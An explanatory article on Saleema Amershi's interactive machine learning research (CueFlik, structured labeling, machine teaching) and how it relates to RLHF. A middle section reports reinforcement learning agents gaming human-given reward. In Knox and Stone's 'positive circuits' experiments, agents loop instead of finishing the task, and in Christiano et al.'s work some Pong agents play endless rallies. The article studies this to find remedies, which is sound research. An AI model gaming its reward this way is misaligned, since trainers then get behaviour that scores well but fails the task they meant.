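# Saleema Amershi's interactive machine learning research and its relation to learning from human feedback

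## How does interactive machine learning work, and what did Amershi add to CueFlik?

Saleema Amershi is a computer scientist who studies how people with no training in machine learning can teach and steer a learning system. She began this work as a doctoral student at the University of Washington and continued it at Microsoft Research. Her field is interactive machine learning, in which a person gives a system input, sees the updated model at once, and chooses the next input in response.

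The input is usually a label, which is a person's judgment about an example, such as "matches" or "does not match". An algorithm uses the labeled examples to build a classifier, a model that sorts new examples. In an interactive system, the end user, the person who will use the model, normally provides the labels, rather than the specialist who builds it. Some systems also use active learning, in which the algorithm selects which examples the user should label, usually those with the least certain classifications, to reduce the number of labels needed.

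Applied machine learning has traditionally been slower. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes specialists who grouped protein structures for a team of biochemists. The specialists computed a grouping, met the biochemists, heard that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small, and recomputed everything for the next meeting. Each round took a long time and could change the model drastically. In interactive machine learning, updates are "rapid, focused, and incremental", meaning that the model changes immediately after each input, in one respect, and by a small amount. A novice can then see what an input did and correct course.

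Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a later and better-known way of training on human judgments, trains a system to score well on a reward learned from those judgments. How far Amershi's research anticipated RLHF depends on what the early studies did.

### Crayons

Amershi and colleagues credit Fails and Olsen with introducing the term "interactive machine learning" to human-computer interaction in 2003, but *Interactive machine learning* (2001), an article in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, had already used it for tools that let users build classifiers themselves. CueFlik followed the pattern of Crayons, a system that Fails and Olsen built for designers of camera-based interfaces who knew nothing about image processing (*Interactive Machine Learning*, 2003).

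A Crayons user paints a few strokes on a picture to mark which pixels are, say, skin and which are background. The system trains a classifier and shows how it classifies the whole picture, and the user then paints over the mistakes. In an example from Fails and Olsen, reproduced in Knox's course slides *Interactive Machine Learning*, the first classifier labeled too much of a hand as background. After the user painted some of the missed skin, the second labeled most of the hand correctly but also labeled some background as skin. Another round of painting corrected that.

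Fails and Olsen contrasted this with "classical" machine learning, where training time hardly matters "as long as it does not take too many days". Crayons had to retrain while the user waited, typically on around 100,000 labeled pixels with more than 150 measurements each. The number of labeled pixels stayed that low only because people painted just the ones that needed correcting. They chose training data based on the last model's errors, which distinguishes the interactive cycle from ordinary labeling done quickly. Knox, who later co-wrote *Power to the People*, adds a second condition to the definition, that the person gives the input on purpose, as a teacher.

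### How CueFlik learns a rule

CueFlik applied the same loop to web image search. James Fogarty of the University of Washington and Desney Tan, Ashish Kapoor and Simon Winder of Microsoft Research built it and presented it at the CHI conference in 2008. Amershi led the follow-up studies from 2009, with Fogarty, Kapoor and Tan as co-authors. In her doctoral dissertation, *Designing for Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning*, Amershi (2012) calls CueFlik an "existing" system and claims new interaction techniques for it.

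Fogarty, Tan and colleagues describe in *CueFlik* (2008) a tool for making distinctions between images that no keyword captures. A search for "stereo" returns many kinds of picture, and someone who wants only product photos has no reliable word to add. The user instead drags in some images that a rule should match and some that it should reject. CueFlik re-ranks the results, and the user adds examples until the ranking looks right. The finished rule also works on later searches, such as "phone" or "car".

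CueFlik first needs a way to measure how different two images are. It computes several component distances, based on hue, saturation, brightness, edges, overall shape and texture. Two pictures with similar colors have a small hue distance even if they show different things. The total distance between images i and j is a weighted sum:

D(i, j) = w₁d₁(i, j) + w₂d₂(i, j) + …

A developer would normally tune the weights by hand for a known problem. Here nobody knows in advance whether the user cares about color or shape, so CueFlik has to learn the weights from the examples. It looks for those that minimize a sum of three terms:

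- the distances D(i, j) between pairs of positive examples;
- the distances D(i, j) between pairs of negative examples;
- Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(−D(i, j)), where i and j run over all the examples.

The first two terms shrink when examples of the same kind lie close together. Alone, they would be minimized by weights that make every image look alike. The third term prevents this because exp(−D) shrinks as examples move apart. Minimizing the whole function therefore pulls each class together and pushes the two classes apart. Since D is linear in the weights, the function is convex, and a standard optimizer can find its minimum fast enough for interactive use. If the user has given only positive examples, CueFlik uses random images from the search results as temporary negatives.

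Scoring a new image takes two numbers: dP, its distance to the nearest positive example, and dN, its distance to the nearest negative one.

score = 1 − dP / (dP + dN)

The score approaches 1 near a positive example and 0 near a negative one, and it is 0.5 when the image is equally far from both.

As an invented example of what the weights do, suppose there are only two component distances, hue and edges. An image's hue and edge distances are 0.1 and 0.9 to the nearest positive example, and 0.8 and 0.2 to the nearest negative. With equal weights of 0.5, dP and dN are both 0.5, and the score is also 0.5. Now suppose the user's positive examples are all mostly yellow and have nothing else in common, so CueFlik puts a weight of 0.9 on hue and 0.1 on edges. Then dP is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, dN is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and the score rises to about 0.80. The image and its nearest examples are the same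 as before, but the score is higher because CueFlik has learned from the user's examples to give hue more weight when it measures similarity.

CueFlik also had two active learning rules. The first picked the images with the smallest gap between dP and dN, which lie on the boundary between the classes. With equal weights, the invented image has a gap of zero, so this rule would pick it first. After reweighting, its gap is 0.56. The second rule multiplied the gap by dP + dN, which favors boundary images in well-populated regions, near examples the user had already labeled. It was meant to find images whose labels would help choose new weights.

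### The 2008 study: what to show the user

Fogarty and colleagues tested the design on twelve volunteers, half of them frequent users of image search. Each volunteer got a printed sheet of ten target images that shared some property, such as being product photos, and had up to two and a half minutes to train a rule on about 1,000 search results. The software hid the targets from the results, so volunteers couldn't train on them directly or see how the rule ranked them. The researchers scored each rule by how many places it moved the targets up the ranking.

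The interface had six versions, one for each combination of two design choices. The first choice was between a "single" display, which showed all the images in ranked order, and a "split" display, which showed only the 50 best and 50 worst matches. The second was whether the images picked by active learning appeared in a separate pane, mixed in with the others, or not at all.

People using the split display made better rules (p ≈ .044), from fewer examples (p ≈ .013), in less time (p ≈ .024). The difference in quality is only just significant, but a second measure of ranking quality also showed an improvement. Using active learning to show people the images that should in theory have taught the system most did not improve their rules. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the active learning heuristics did not visibly help when people could choose what to label.

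Fogarty and colleagues suggested that the split display did better because people who see only the top and bottom of a ranking stop when those look right, while people who see all of it keep correcting small errors in the middle, where any rule is unreliable. The images there are odd cases almost by definition, and labeling many of them may push the weights toward irrelevant features. The experiment did not test this explanation, but Amershi's studies later measured a problem it anticipated.

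Rules also carried over to new searches reasonably well. When people could keep a rule across three related queries, they gave 17.4 examples on average and spent 119 seconds, compared with 24.2 examples and about 134 seconds when they started over each time. The quality of the rules did not differ significantly.

In a final task, participants invented their own concepts, such as "sports action shots" and "religious iconography". CueFlik has no information about what a picture depicts, but many of these rules worked because the pictures people wanted also looked different from the rest. Among the results for "football", for example, action shots tend to stand out visually, since they may be close-ups that show little of the green field. Appearance did not always match subject, though. Some participants built a good visual rule and then tried to refine it with images chosen for their subject.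 They expected the visual part of the rule to stay fixed, so they found the resulting changes in the ranking unpredictable.

### The 2009 study: overviews, and training past the best model

The split display may have helped people because it showed a small set of images in two panels, or because it showed the images the model was most certain about. In *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (2009), Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues favored the first explanation. A high-certainty image is very similar to one the user has already labeled, so labeling it teaches the model little. They kept the two panels but used them to give an overview. One panel showed a small set of images chosen to represent everything the current rule would accept, and the other showed a set representing everything it would reject.

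To build an overview, the software first has to divide the unlabeled images between the two panels. It links each image to its ten nearest neighbors and measures distance along the links, so that an image in the middle of a cluster goes with that cluster even when a stray example from the other class happens to be closer in a straight line. It converts these path distances G into similarities, k(i, j) = exp(−G(i, j)² / mean of G²), and then picks images one at a time. Each pick maximizes the ratio

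[1 − K(i,S) K(S,S)⁻¹ K(S,i)] / [1 − K(i,U) K(U,U)⁻¹ K(U,i)]

where S is the set already chosen, U is the set of remaining images other than i, and each K is a table of similarities. The numerator is large when the chosen images give little information about image i. The denominator is small when the unchosen ones give a lot. The winner is therefore unlike anything already on display and typical of what is still missing from it. This was the "global" overview. A "projected" overview found the main directions in which the images varied and picked a series along each. Both came in a second version that showed the chosen images together with their nearest neighbors, to help people see what a picture was supposed to stand for.

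Twenty people used all four overviews and the older high-certainty display. With each, they trained one easy concept and one difficult one, spending up to four minutes per concept. Every display held 42 images per panel. The score was the average rank of the ten hidden targets among roughly 1,000 images, so lower scores were better. Amershi and colleagues also identified the user's best model in each session, defined as the first to come within 5% of the best score that person reached on that task.

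| Measure | Overviews | High-certainty images | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean target rank, final model | 178 | 223 | .003 |
| Total training time | 197 s | 176 s | .006 |
| Mean target rank, best model | 128 | 149 | .012 |
| Time to best model | 108 s | 120 s | .294 |
| Labeling actions to best model | 6.39 | 8.63 | .050 |
| Ranks lost after best model | 49 | 74 | .065 |
| Time spent after best model | 89 s | 56 s | .002 |

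With overviews, people trained better models, both at their best point and at the end. They spent longer overall, but only because they continued for longer after reaching their best model, which took about as long as with the older display. They needed fewer actions to reach their best model, and their models declined less afterwards, but both differences were only marginally significant. The number of images they labeled to reach their best model did not differ. In *Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning*, a summary of the CueFlik studies, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2011) later wrote that overviews gave better best models "with fewer examples", which is more than the original data support.

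Overviews without neighbors produced better final models (159 against 197), and participants' best models were also better (119 against 138). Neighbors may have helped people reach their best model sooner, though that difference too was marginal, and some participants complained that too many of the images were duplicates. It seems that variety in the display improved the models, and that both the neighbors and the high-certainty images took up space that could have shown more varied images.

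The more lasting finding is that in every condition people kept training after their model had stopped improving, and it got worse. In *Designing for End-User Interactive Concept Learning in CueFlik* (2009), a short workshop note, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues use the term decay for this, when the user keeps adding examples that hurt the model. With overviews, people spent an average of 89 of their 197 seconds training past the best point. They noticed that something was wrong, and one said, "As I kept going it did worse". But they could not tell when the decline had started, because the software did not show them during training how their model ranked the ten targets.

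Part of the measured loss comes from picking the best model with hindsight. Because scores fluctuate from one label to the next, that model will nearly always beat the last one, even if the later labels do no systematic harm. But chance alone does not explain why the loss would depend on the display. Dividing the averages gives a loss of about 0.5 ranks per second with overviews and about 1.3 with high-certainty images. Amershi and colleagues took the lower rate as further evidence that overviews led people to better examples. However, they also noted that overviews include atypical images from the edges of each class, which can make a good model look unfinished.

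### The 2010 study: undo and history

People who cannot tell when to stop might still be able to go back and change earlier labels. Someone training a model may want to try different labels and compare the results. In *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010) pointed out that earlier research assumed the system always asks the user "what class is this object?", a question that gives the user no reason to take back an answer.

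Amershi and her colleagues added revision and a history display to CueFlik and tested what each contributed. Revision let users remove examples, undo and redo actions, or return to an earlier model with a click. The history display showed snapshots of the top-ranked images under each recent model and a plot of each model's estimated reliability. The estimate came from leave-one-out cross-validation, a standard technique that sets aside one labeled example at a time, trains on the rest, and checks whether the resulting model classifies the excluded example correctly.

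According to the 2011 summary by Amershi and colleagues, people used revision in 68% of the tasks where they had it and ended with better models in the same amount of time. One participant compared working without it to "typing on a keyboard without a backspace key". But the 2010 paper's abstract limits the gain in quality to "difficult concepts", which makes sense because a person who gets a simple rule right in a few steps has little to undo. Decay still appeared in every condition, and revision helps only people who notice that the model got worse.

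The history display was meant to help with that, but it led people to spend more time and take more actions without making better models. Amershi and colleagues found that people tried to maximize the reliability plot instead of concentrating on the results. One participant said, "I wanted the graph to go up." The plot used cross-validation, which checks a person's labels against each other and gives no information about images the person has not labeled. A user could raise the score by adding easy examples that resemble earlier ones, even though the model learns least from these. A specialist would know to discount the score for that reason, but the participants had no such training.

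Amershi and colleagues argued in 2011 that their techniques should work in other applications because nothing in them depends on images. The CueFlik studies are too narrow to establish this. They all used one application and mostly simple visual concepts, such as clipart, portraits or quiet scenery, and some had only twelve or twenty participants. In the 2008 and 2009 comparisons, the experimenters also chose the concept and gave participants ten printed pictures of it. The scores therefore measure how well people could convey a concept someone else had defined, which is easier than labeling while still deciding what the label should mean.

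## What did her later work find about people as teachers of models?

In her later work, Amershi studied what kinds of input people want to give when they teach a model, what they mean by that input, and whether they know in advance what they are trying to teach.

In *Power to the People*, Amershi and colleagues argue that the user and the learning system influence each other so closely that researchers cannot study either one alone. One of their examples is the Wekinator, a system by Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman in which a musician trains a neural network to turn gestures into sounds. Students who used it learned to give cleaner examples, and some changed the instrument they had in mind to suit what the network could learn. A professional cellist training it to recognize her playing found that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. A test on a fixed dataset would not have shown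 any of this, because the data and the goal changed during training.

Amershi wrote the article, a review, with Maya Cakmak, Bradley Knox and Todd Kulesza, and all four contributed equally. Her own experiments in it are the CueFlik ones. Most of the evidence about how people teach comes from other researchers, including her co-authors, and much of it contradicts the assumptions about people built into learning algorithms.

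### People are not oracles

Much learning theory assumes an oracle, a labeler who answers every question correctly and never tires. Active learning relies heavily on this assumption. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz tested it in 2010 with people who taught a robot by example. The robot learned faster when it asked questions than when it waited for people to choose the examples, but participants found the constant questions annoying and the exchange one-sided. Some said they would "turn their brain off" or "lose track of what they were teaching", and they came to understand less about how the robot learned. Guillory and Bilmes reported similar findings for a movie recommender.

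The loss of understanding is probably a bigger problem than the annoyance, because people who no longer know what the model has learned are less able to choose useful examples or notice mistakes.

Cakmak and Thomaz tried having the robot ask less often. In one version, it asked only under certain conditions that depended on how good the person's own examples were. In another, it asked only when the person said "do you have any questions?" Both versions learned as fast as the robot that always asked, and people preferred them to robots that always or never asked. They liked the second version best because it left them in control. People seem to have objected more to the timing of the questions and the lack of control than to being asked.

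### Why praise can keep an agent from its goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and looks for the behavior that earns the most reward over time. A programmer usually writes the rule that assigns the reward. Several research groups instead let a person give the reward while watching the agent, for example by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval.

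People who train agents this way mostly give approval. Thomaz and Breazeal found that 16 of their 18 participants gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when the agent generally performed worst. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone reported the same bias in 45 of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. The other person gave equal amounts of reward and punishment. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment.

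Suppose an agent can reach its goal in 5 steps and its trainer gives +1 for each, so it has earned 5 when the task ends. If it instead wanders for 100 steps, and the trainer gives an average of +0.2 per step as encouragement, it earns 20. An agent that maximizes its total reward will therefore wander, even though the trainer rated the useful steps five times as highly. A bonus of 30 for reaching the goal would raise the first total to 35, but the agent could beat that by wandering for 200 steps. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem. If any repeatable loop of behavior earns more reward than punishment, an agent with no time limit can collect more by staying in the loop than by finishing.

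How strongly the problem appears depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards. The agent maximizes

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and so on. In the invented example, the two options are worth:

| γ | 5 steps to the goal | 100 steps of wandering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
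| 0.99 | 4.9 | 12.7 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

A short-sighted agent goes to the goal, and a far-sighted one avoids it.

Knox and Stone found this pattern in two experiments. In the first, they used 19 reward models to train new agents on the hill-driving task. Each model had been trained on human judgments to predict what reward a person would give. With γ at 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ at 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents earned more predicted reward as they got worse at the task. However, the people whose judgments trained these models had been teaching agents that considered only immediate reward, and they may have adapted their feedback to that.

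The second experiment removed this problem by having 42 people train an agent live, each with one of five values of γ. The agent had to cross a grid of 30 squares. Success declined steadily as γ rose, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was clear (p = .0006) even though each group had only seven to ten people. Of the 42 reward models, 35 had at least one positive circuit.

The simplest remedy is to set γ to 0, so that the agent considers only the immediate reward. Knox and Stone noticed that every earlier project of this kind had used unusually heavy discounting, which nobody had pointed out before. The drawback is that the person has to approve or disapprove of each step, and the agent learns what to do in each situation without learning what the goal is.

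The following year, Knox and Stone tried a different remedy in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*. When the agent reached the goal, it went straight back to the start, so reaching the goal no longer ended its reward. In the invented example, the agent can now make 20 trips to the goal in 100 steps and earn 100, compared with 20 for wandering. With this change, agents did about equally well at every γ below 1.

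The far-sighted agents had also learned about the goal itself. Of the 19 agents that Knox and Stone's participants trained successfully with γ at 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten squares off the usual path. When the experimenters blocked that path, 9 of the 19 found another way, but none of the agents with γ below 0.9 did.

This remedy worked on a grid so small that the agent could update its estimate for every square about 40 times per step, which isn't possible in larger tasks. When Knox and Stone switched to an algorithm that mostly updated squares near the agent, performance fell sharply (p = .0001). They suspect that positive reward made the agent value familiar squares above unexplored ones, so it stayed where it was. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), a longer article on the same research, presents it as a case where studying the human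 trainers improved performance beyond what a standard algorithm would have achieved. That is also the main argument of *Power to the People*.

### Feedback as guidance, and more than labels

People also use reward for purposes the algorithm is not designed for. Thomaz and Breazeal had people train a simulated agent to bake a cake by dragging the mouse, with longer drags giving stronger reward or punishment. Users could attach feedback to an object but were told they could not direct the agent's next action. Many tried anyway, for example by rewarding an empty bowl when the agent could pick it up.

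An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would treat that as praise for whatever the agent had just done, and so learn the wrong lesson. Thomaz and Breazeal changed the interface and the algorithm to accept guidance about future actions, and the agent learned significantly better. In a study by Kaochar and colleagues, people teaching a simulated drone could choose among demonstrations, examples of concepts, and feedback. Nobody taught by feedback alone, and people generally gave feedback after using the other methods.

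In 2007, Stumpf and colleagues removed the restrictions of an interface by showing people paper mock-ups of an email classifier's decisions, with explanations, and asking them to correct its mistakes however they liked. Paper made it obvious that the system was unfinished, which was meant to encourage criticism. The participants gave about 500 pieces of feedback, nearly all of which would have been lost in a system that accepts only labels. They suggested other features for the classifier to consider, said which features should count for more or less, and proposed changes to how it extracted information from the text.

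Amershi and colleagues warn that giving people more control or more explanation does not automatically produce a better system, and two of the studies they review support the warning. Rosenthal and Dey tested what information helps people label emails and sensor recordings correctly. People were most accurate when they saw enough context and the system's predicted label, but not how uncertain the system was.

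In a 2011 study, Kulesza and colleagues let people ask why a text classifier had made a decision and then adjust the weight it gave to particular words. Most participants made their classifiers significantly more accurate, but they all had difficulties. They had trouble choosing among thousands of words and could not follow how changing one word's weight affected messages that seemed unrelated.

CueFlik's history display could have been another example, because only the undo function had helped people produce better models. *Power to the People* instead credits the two features together.

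### When the meaning of a label changes

Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, questioned an assumption behind all these studies, that people know what they want to teach. They introduced the term concept evolution for changes in a person's idea of what a label means as the person sees more examples. Someone labeling travel websites, for instance, may accept an airline's home page and reject a similar page an hour later, so the labels contradict each other even though the person was careful both times. Researchers later described a similar problem, criteria drift, in people who judge the output of language models.

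To find out how common this is, the researchers asked nine machine learning experts to label the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. Amershi (2016) reported in a conference keynote, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, that the experts gave the same label both times to 81.7% of the pages on average. Each expert therefore changed about 37 labels on average. For six of the nine, the change was significant on a test of symmetry, which checks whether switches in one direction outnumber switches in the other. Random slips should roughly cancel out, so these six had probably become stricter or more lenient.

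Kulesza and colleagues proposed structured labeling as a solution. In ordinary labeling, a person who sorts pictures into "cat" and "not cat" has to make a final decision about the first lion or cat poster that comes up. Structured labeling lets them put the lions in their own group, with a tag as a reminder, and move the whole group later if they change their mind. They can also merge or split groups. An assisted version recommends a group for each new item and shows similar items.

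In a controlled lab study, people who used structured labeling revised their labels more often and labeled more consistently, and they preferred it to the ordinary method. Consistent labels can still be wrong, but when the labeler alone decides what a category means, there is no outside answer to check them against.

The problem gets harder when a crowd of workers does the labeling, because each worker may have a different idea of the category. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, point out that writing complete guidelines is often impractical even for concepts that seem simple. The usual quality controls screen workers or look for poor work, which does not help when the instructions are ambiguous. A worker who labels lions as cats may have read the instructions as carefully as one who doesn't, but a system that rejects minority answers will mark one of them wrong.

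When workers disagree, Revolt has them identify the ambiguous category behind the disagreement, so that the person who commissioned the labels can decide how to handle it. Ordinary quality control would discard the disagreement as error. Park (2024) later tested a related idea with 16 participants. Crowd workers suggested changes to practitioners' label sets, which helped the practitioners find weaknesses in them.

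### Machine teaching

By 2016 Amershi was a member of the Machine Teaching Group at Microsoft Research. In the position paper *Machine Teaching*, Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017) define the group's subject as research that tries to make the person who builds a model more productive, whereas machine learning research tries to improve the learning algorithm. They measure success in machine teaching by how well the model performs relative to the human effort involved, and by whether people can interpret the model, maintain it and share the work.

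In one of their examples, someone building a classifier for gardening websites counts botanical gardens as gardening, then decides that they don't belong. With ordinary labels, the person has to find and relabel every such page. If they had labeled botanical gardens as a separate sub-concept, they could move the whole category in one step. The extra labels don't help the algorithm, but they save the teacher a lot of work. The idea is close to structured labeling, and Simard and colleagues cite the 2014 study when they discuss concept evolution.

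In their account, a teacher does much more than label:

- The teacher looks for informative examples. A search for "source of proteins", for instance, might turn up insect recipes that a recipe classifier has never seen.
- The teacher labels examples and can postpone a decision on ambiguous ones.
- The teacher states how labels are related, such as that tennis is a sport.
- The teacher chooses features, which are measurable properties such as whether a page contains the word "recipe".
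- The teacher breaks a difficult concept into simpler ones, each of which can have its own model.

The teacher works in a loop, finding an example the model gets wrong and adding it to the training set. If the retrained model can fit all its training examples, the teacher looks for another error. If it can't, the teacher either corrects a wrong label or adds a feature the model lacks to separate the examples. The model therefore becomes more complex only in response to an error someone has seen. Simard and colleagues call uncertainty sampling, the usual active learning rule, "trivial and uninteresting" for this purpose, because ambiguous examples do not help a person think of new concepts.

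Simard and colleagues proposed a separate discipline because they thought the main obstacles lay outside the algorithms. In the typical product group they describe, one person writes labeling guidelines and sends perhaps 50,000 examples to outside labelers, then finds that the guidelines were wrong and starts again. Specialists choose an algorithm, and engineers adjust the features. Each round takes weeks, and by the next round, the people who remember why the data looks as it does may have left. Simard and colleagues wanted a single person who knows the subject to do the whole job. They estimated that the world had tens of thousands of machine learning experts and tens of millions of people with suitable knowledge of their own fields.

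In *Human-Centered Machine Learning*, a lecture at the University of Washington, Amershi (2016) was more specific about when this kind of teaching is appropriate. Tools such as Crayons trade some model performance and flexibility for speed and simplicity. That trade is good for novices whose data can be judged at a glance, but poor for experts who need custom features or when the labels come from elsewhere.

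Machine teaching is also the name of a mathematical field that studies a different problem. Researchers in that field assume that the teacher knows the correct model and how the learner works, and they look for the best training set, often the smallest, that will produce that model. Suppose a learner places the boundary between two classes halfway between the nearest examples on either side. To teach it a boundary at 50, a teacher needs only two examples, one at 49 and one at 51. The teachers Simard and colleagues have in mind could not do this, because they do not know the algorithm and cannot state their own concept exactly. If they could state it exactly, they would write it as a program and would not need machine learning.

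Simard and colleagues support the new discipline with argument and experience rather than experiments. They asked dozens of software engineers whether they could program the game Tetris within a month, and nearly all were confident. A handful of machine learning experts were much less sure that they could teach a computer to recognize kitchen utensils in that time. Simard and colleagues attributed the difference to programmers' habit of breaking problems into parts. The utensil task has since become routine for general-purpose image models, mainly because of larger models and more data. Simard and colleagues acknowledge that powerful algorithms may be the better strategy where labeled data is plentiful, such as in computer vision.

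The teaching loop also doesn't specify how to find the model's errors efficiently or how to tell when the model is good enough, both of which are difficult. For deciding when the model is good enough, Simard and colleagues suggest pausing after the teacher has spent a set amount of time. CueFlik's users also had difficulty knowing when to stop.

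## How closely is RLHF related to interactive machine learning?

RLHF and CueFlik both learn from people's judgments of examples, but RLHF does so indirectly. It uses the judgments to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output, and then uses the reward model to train the system. A few hundred or a few thousand judgments can therefore guide far more training than anyone could watch.

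### How RLHF works

Raters usually compare outputs instead of scoring them. They look at two outputs, A and B, and say which is better. The reward model gives each output a number r, and developers fit it to the raters' choices with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two rewards are equal, each output has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's reward is higher by 1, A's chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Fitting the model means making the raters' choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives to each choice. When the model's reward for A is higher by 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so the choices to which the model gave a low probability change it most.

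The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. A rater who tends to praise everything still has to choose the better of two options, so comparisons avoid the bias toward positive reward that Knox and Stone found.

In the last step, reinforcement learning changes the system so that its outputs earn more predicted reward. With a language model, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The system then maximizes

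r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the probability that the model now gives to that response, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at an invented value of 0.5, a response that has become 20 times as likely as before loses 0.5 × ln 20, or about 1.5, and its predicted reward has to be high enough to make up for that.

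### From video clips to language models

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds, taking three to five seconds per comparison. With about 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks without seeing the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, agents did better with human feedback than with the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars. In Qbert, the agents never got past the first level.

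The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

Two of Christiano and colleagues' tests seem to echo the CueFlik studies. In one, the reward model received only comparisons collected at the start of training. It learned only part of the goal, and in Pong some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. The researchers concluded that human feedback must be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". Crayons depended on the same principle, since its users labeled whatever the current model got wrong. The other test examined active learning, in which the system chose the pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Active learning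 had not visibly helped CueFlik's volunteers either.

However, both tests in the 2017 paper used an oracle, a program that answered every question from the true score. The results are therefore evidence about learning algorithms but not about the people who teach them, whom Amershi studied.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied RLHF to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then used another 31,000 prompts, with no human labels, for reinforcement learning.

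The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The largest InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage took about 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's training. Ouyang and colleagues could have repeated the cycle of ranking and training indefinitely, but most of their comparisons were of outputs from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Human feedback was therefore less intertwined with training than Christiano and colleagues had recommended.

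### What human comparisons do now

RLHF was the best-known part of language-model training when ChatGPT appeared. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; February 2026 edition) describes it as one part of a longer process. Developers first train a model on example answers, then use preferences to adjust style and other qualities that are hard to specify. They also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rather than a person checks the answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem.

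AI systems also supply some of the preferences. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model judges outputs against written principles. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes that developers often train on synthetic data generated from such documents, but that human feedback "continues to play a central role". Lambert writes that no one has published the balance between human and AI preference data for the latest models, and that many teams new to RLHF skip human data because it is expensive and slow to collect. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and reveal little about how they do it.

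### Does RLHF descend from this research?

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, is the best candidate for an ancestor of RLHF that is close to Amershi's work. Like RLHF, it uses a learned model of human judgments. The model predicts a person's approval or disapproval, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. However, TAMER's trainers gave ratings live and did not compare outputs. A later version, Deep TAMER, used deep networks to train agents on Atari games, according to *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025).

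*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists TAMER among the early methods that learned directly from human reward. It traces modern RLHF to a different source, preference-based reinforcement learning, which infers goals from choices between behaviors or actions. Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues introduced that approach independently in 2011.

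The 2017 paper supports this account. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two later papers by Akrour and colleagues, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson and colleagues (2012). They cite Knox and Stone's 2009 and 2013 papers and Knox's dissertation as related work. They note that TAMER also learns a reward function, but in much simpler settings where the agent can learn the task quickly.

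The papers by Christiano and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues do not cite Amershi. Neither does the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, although it covers human-computer interaction at length. Ouyang and colleagues do not cite Knox either. Researchers can absorb ideas without citing them, but the published record contains no sign that Amershi's work shaped the method.

Knox, who co-wrote *Power to the People* with Amershi, is the clearest personal link between her work and RLHF, though the connection comes from research he did without her. Christiano and colleagues cite his work, including the 2013 experiment with the agent that returned to the start. He has since moved on to language models. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Zhang, Knox and Choi on teaching language models to ask clarifying questions.

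### One person's model and everyone's model

Kaufmann and colleagues classify RLHF as a kind of interactive reinforcement learning, but they add a condition that CueFlik would fail. The system must be able to continue training without waiting for the person, who need not be present the whole time. CueFlik does nothing until its user acts. InstructGPT differs from it in several other ways:

| | CueFlik | InstructGPT |
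| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose intent counts | The user's | A mixture of the developer's, the raters' and the customers' |
| Who gives feedback | The same user | About 40 hired contractors |
| Form of feedback | Images that match or do not match | Written answers and rankings of responses |
| When the effect is visible | At once | After training two models |
| Whether the person can undo it | Yes, in the 2010 version | No; the developer would have to retrain |
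| Scale | About 20 labels for one person's rule | Rankings for 33,000 prompts, for one model that many people use |

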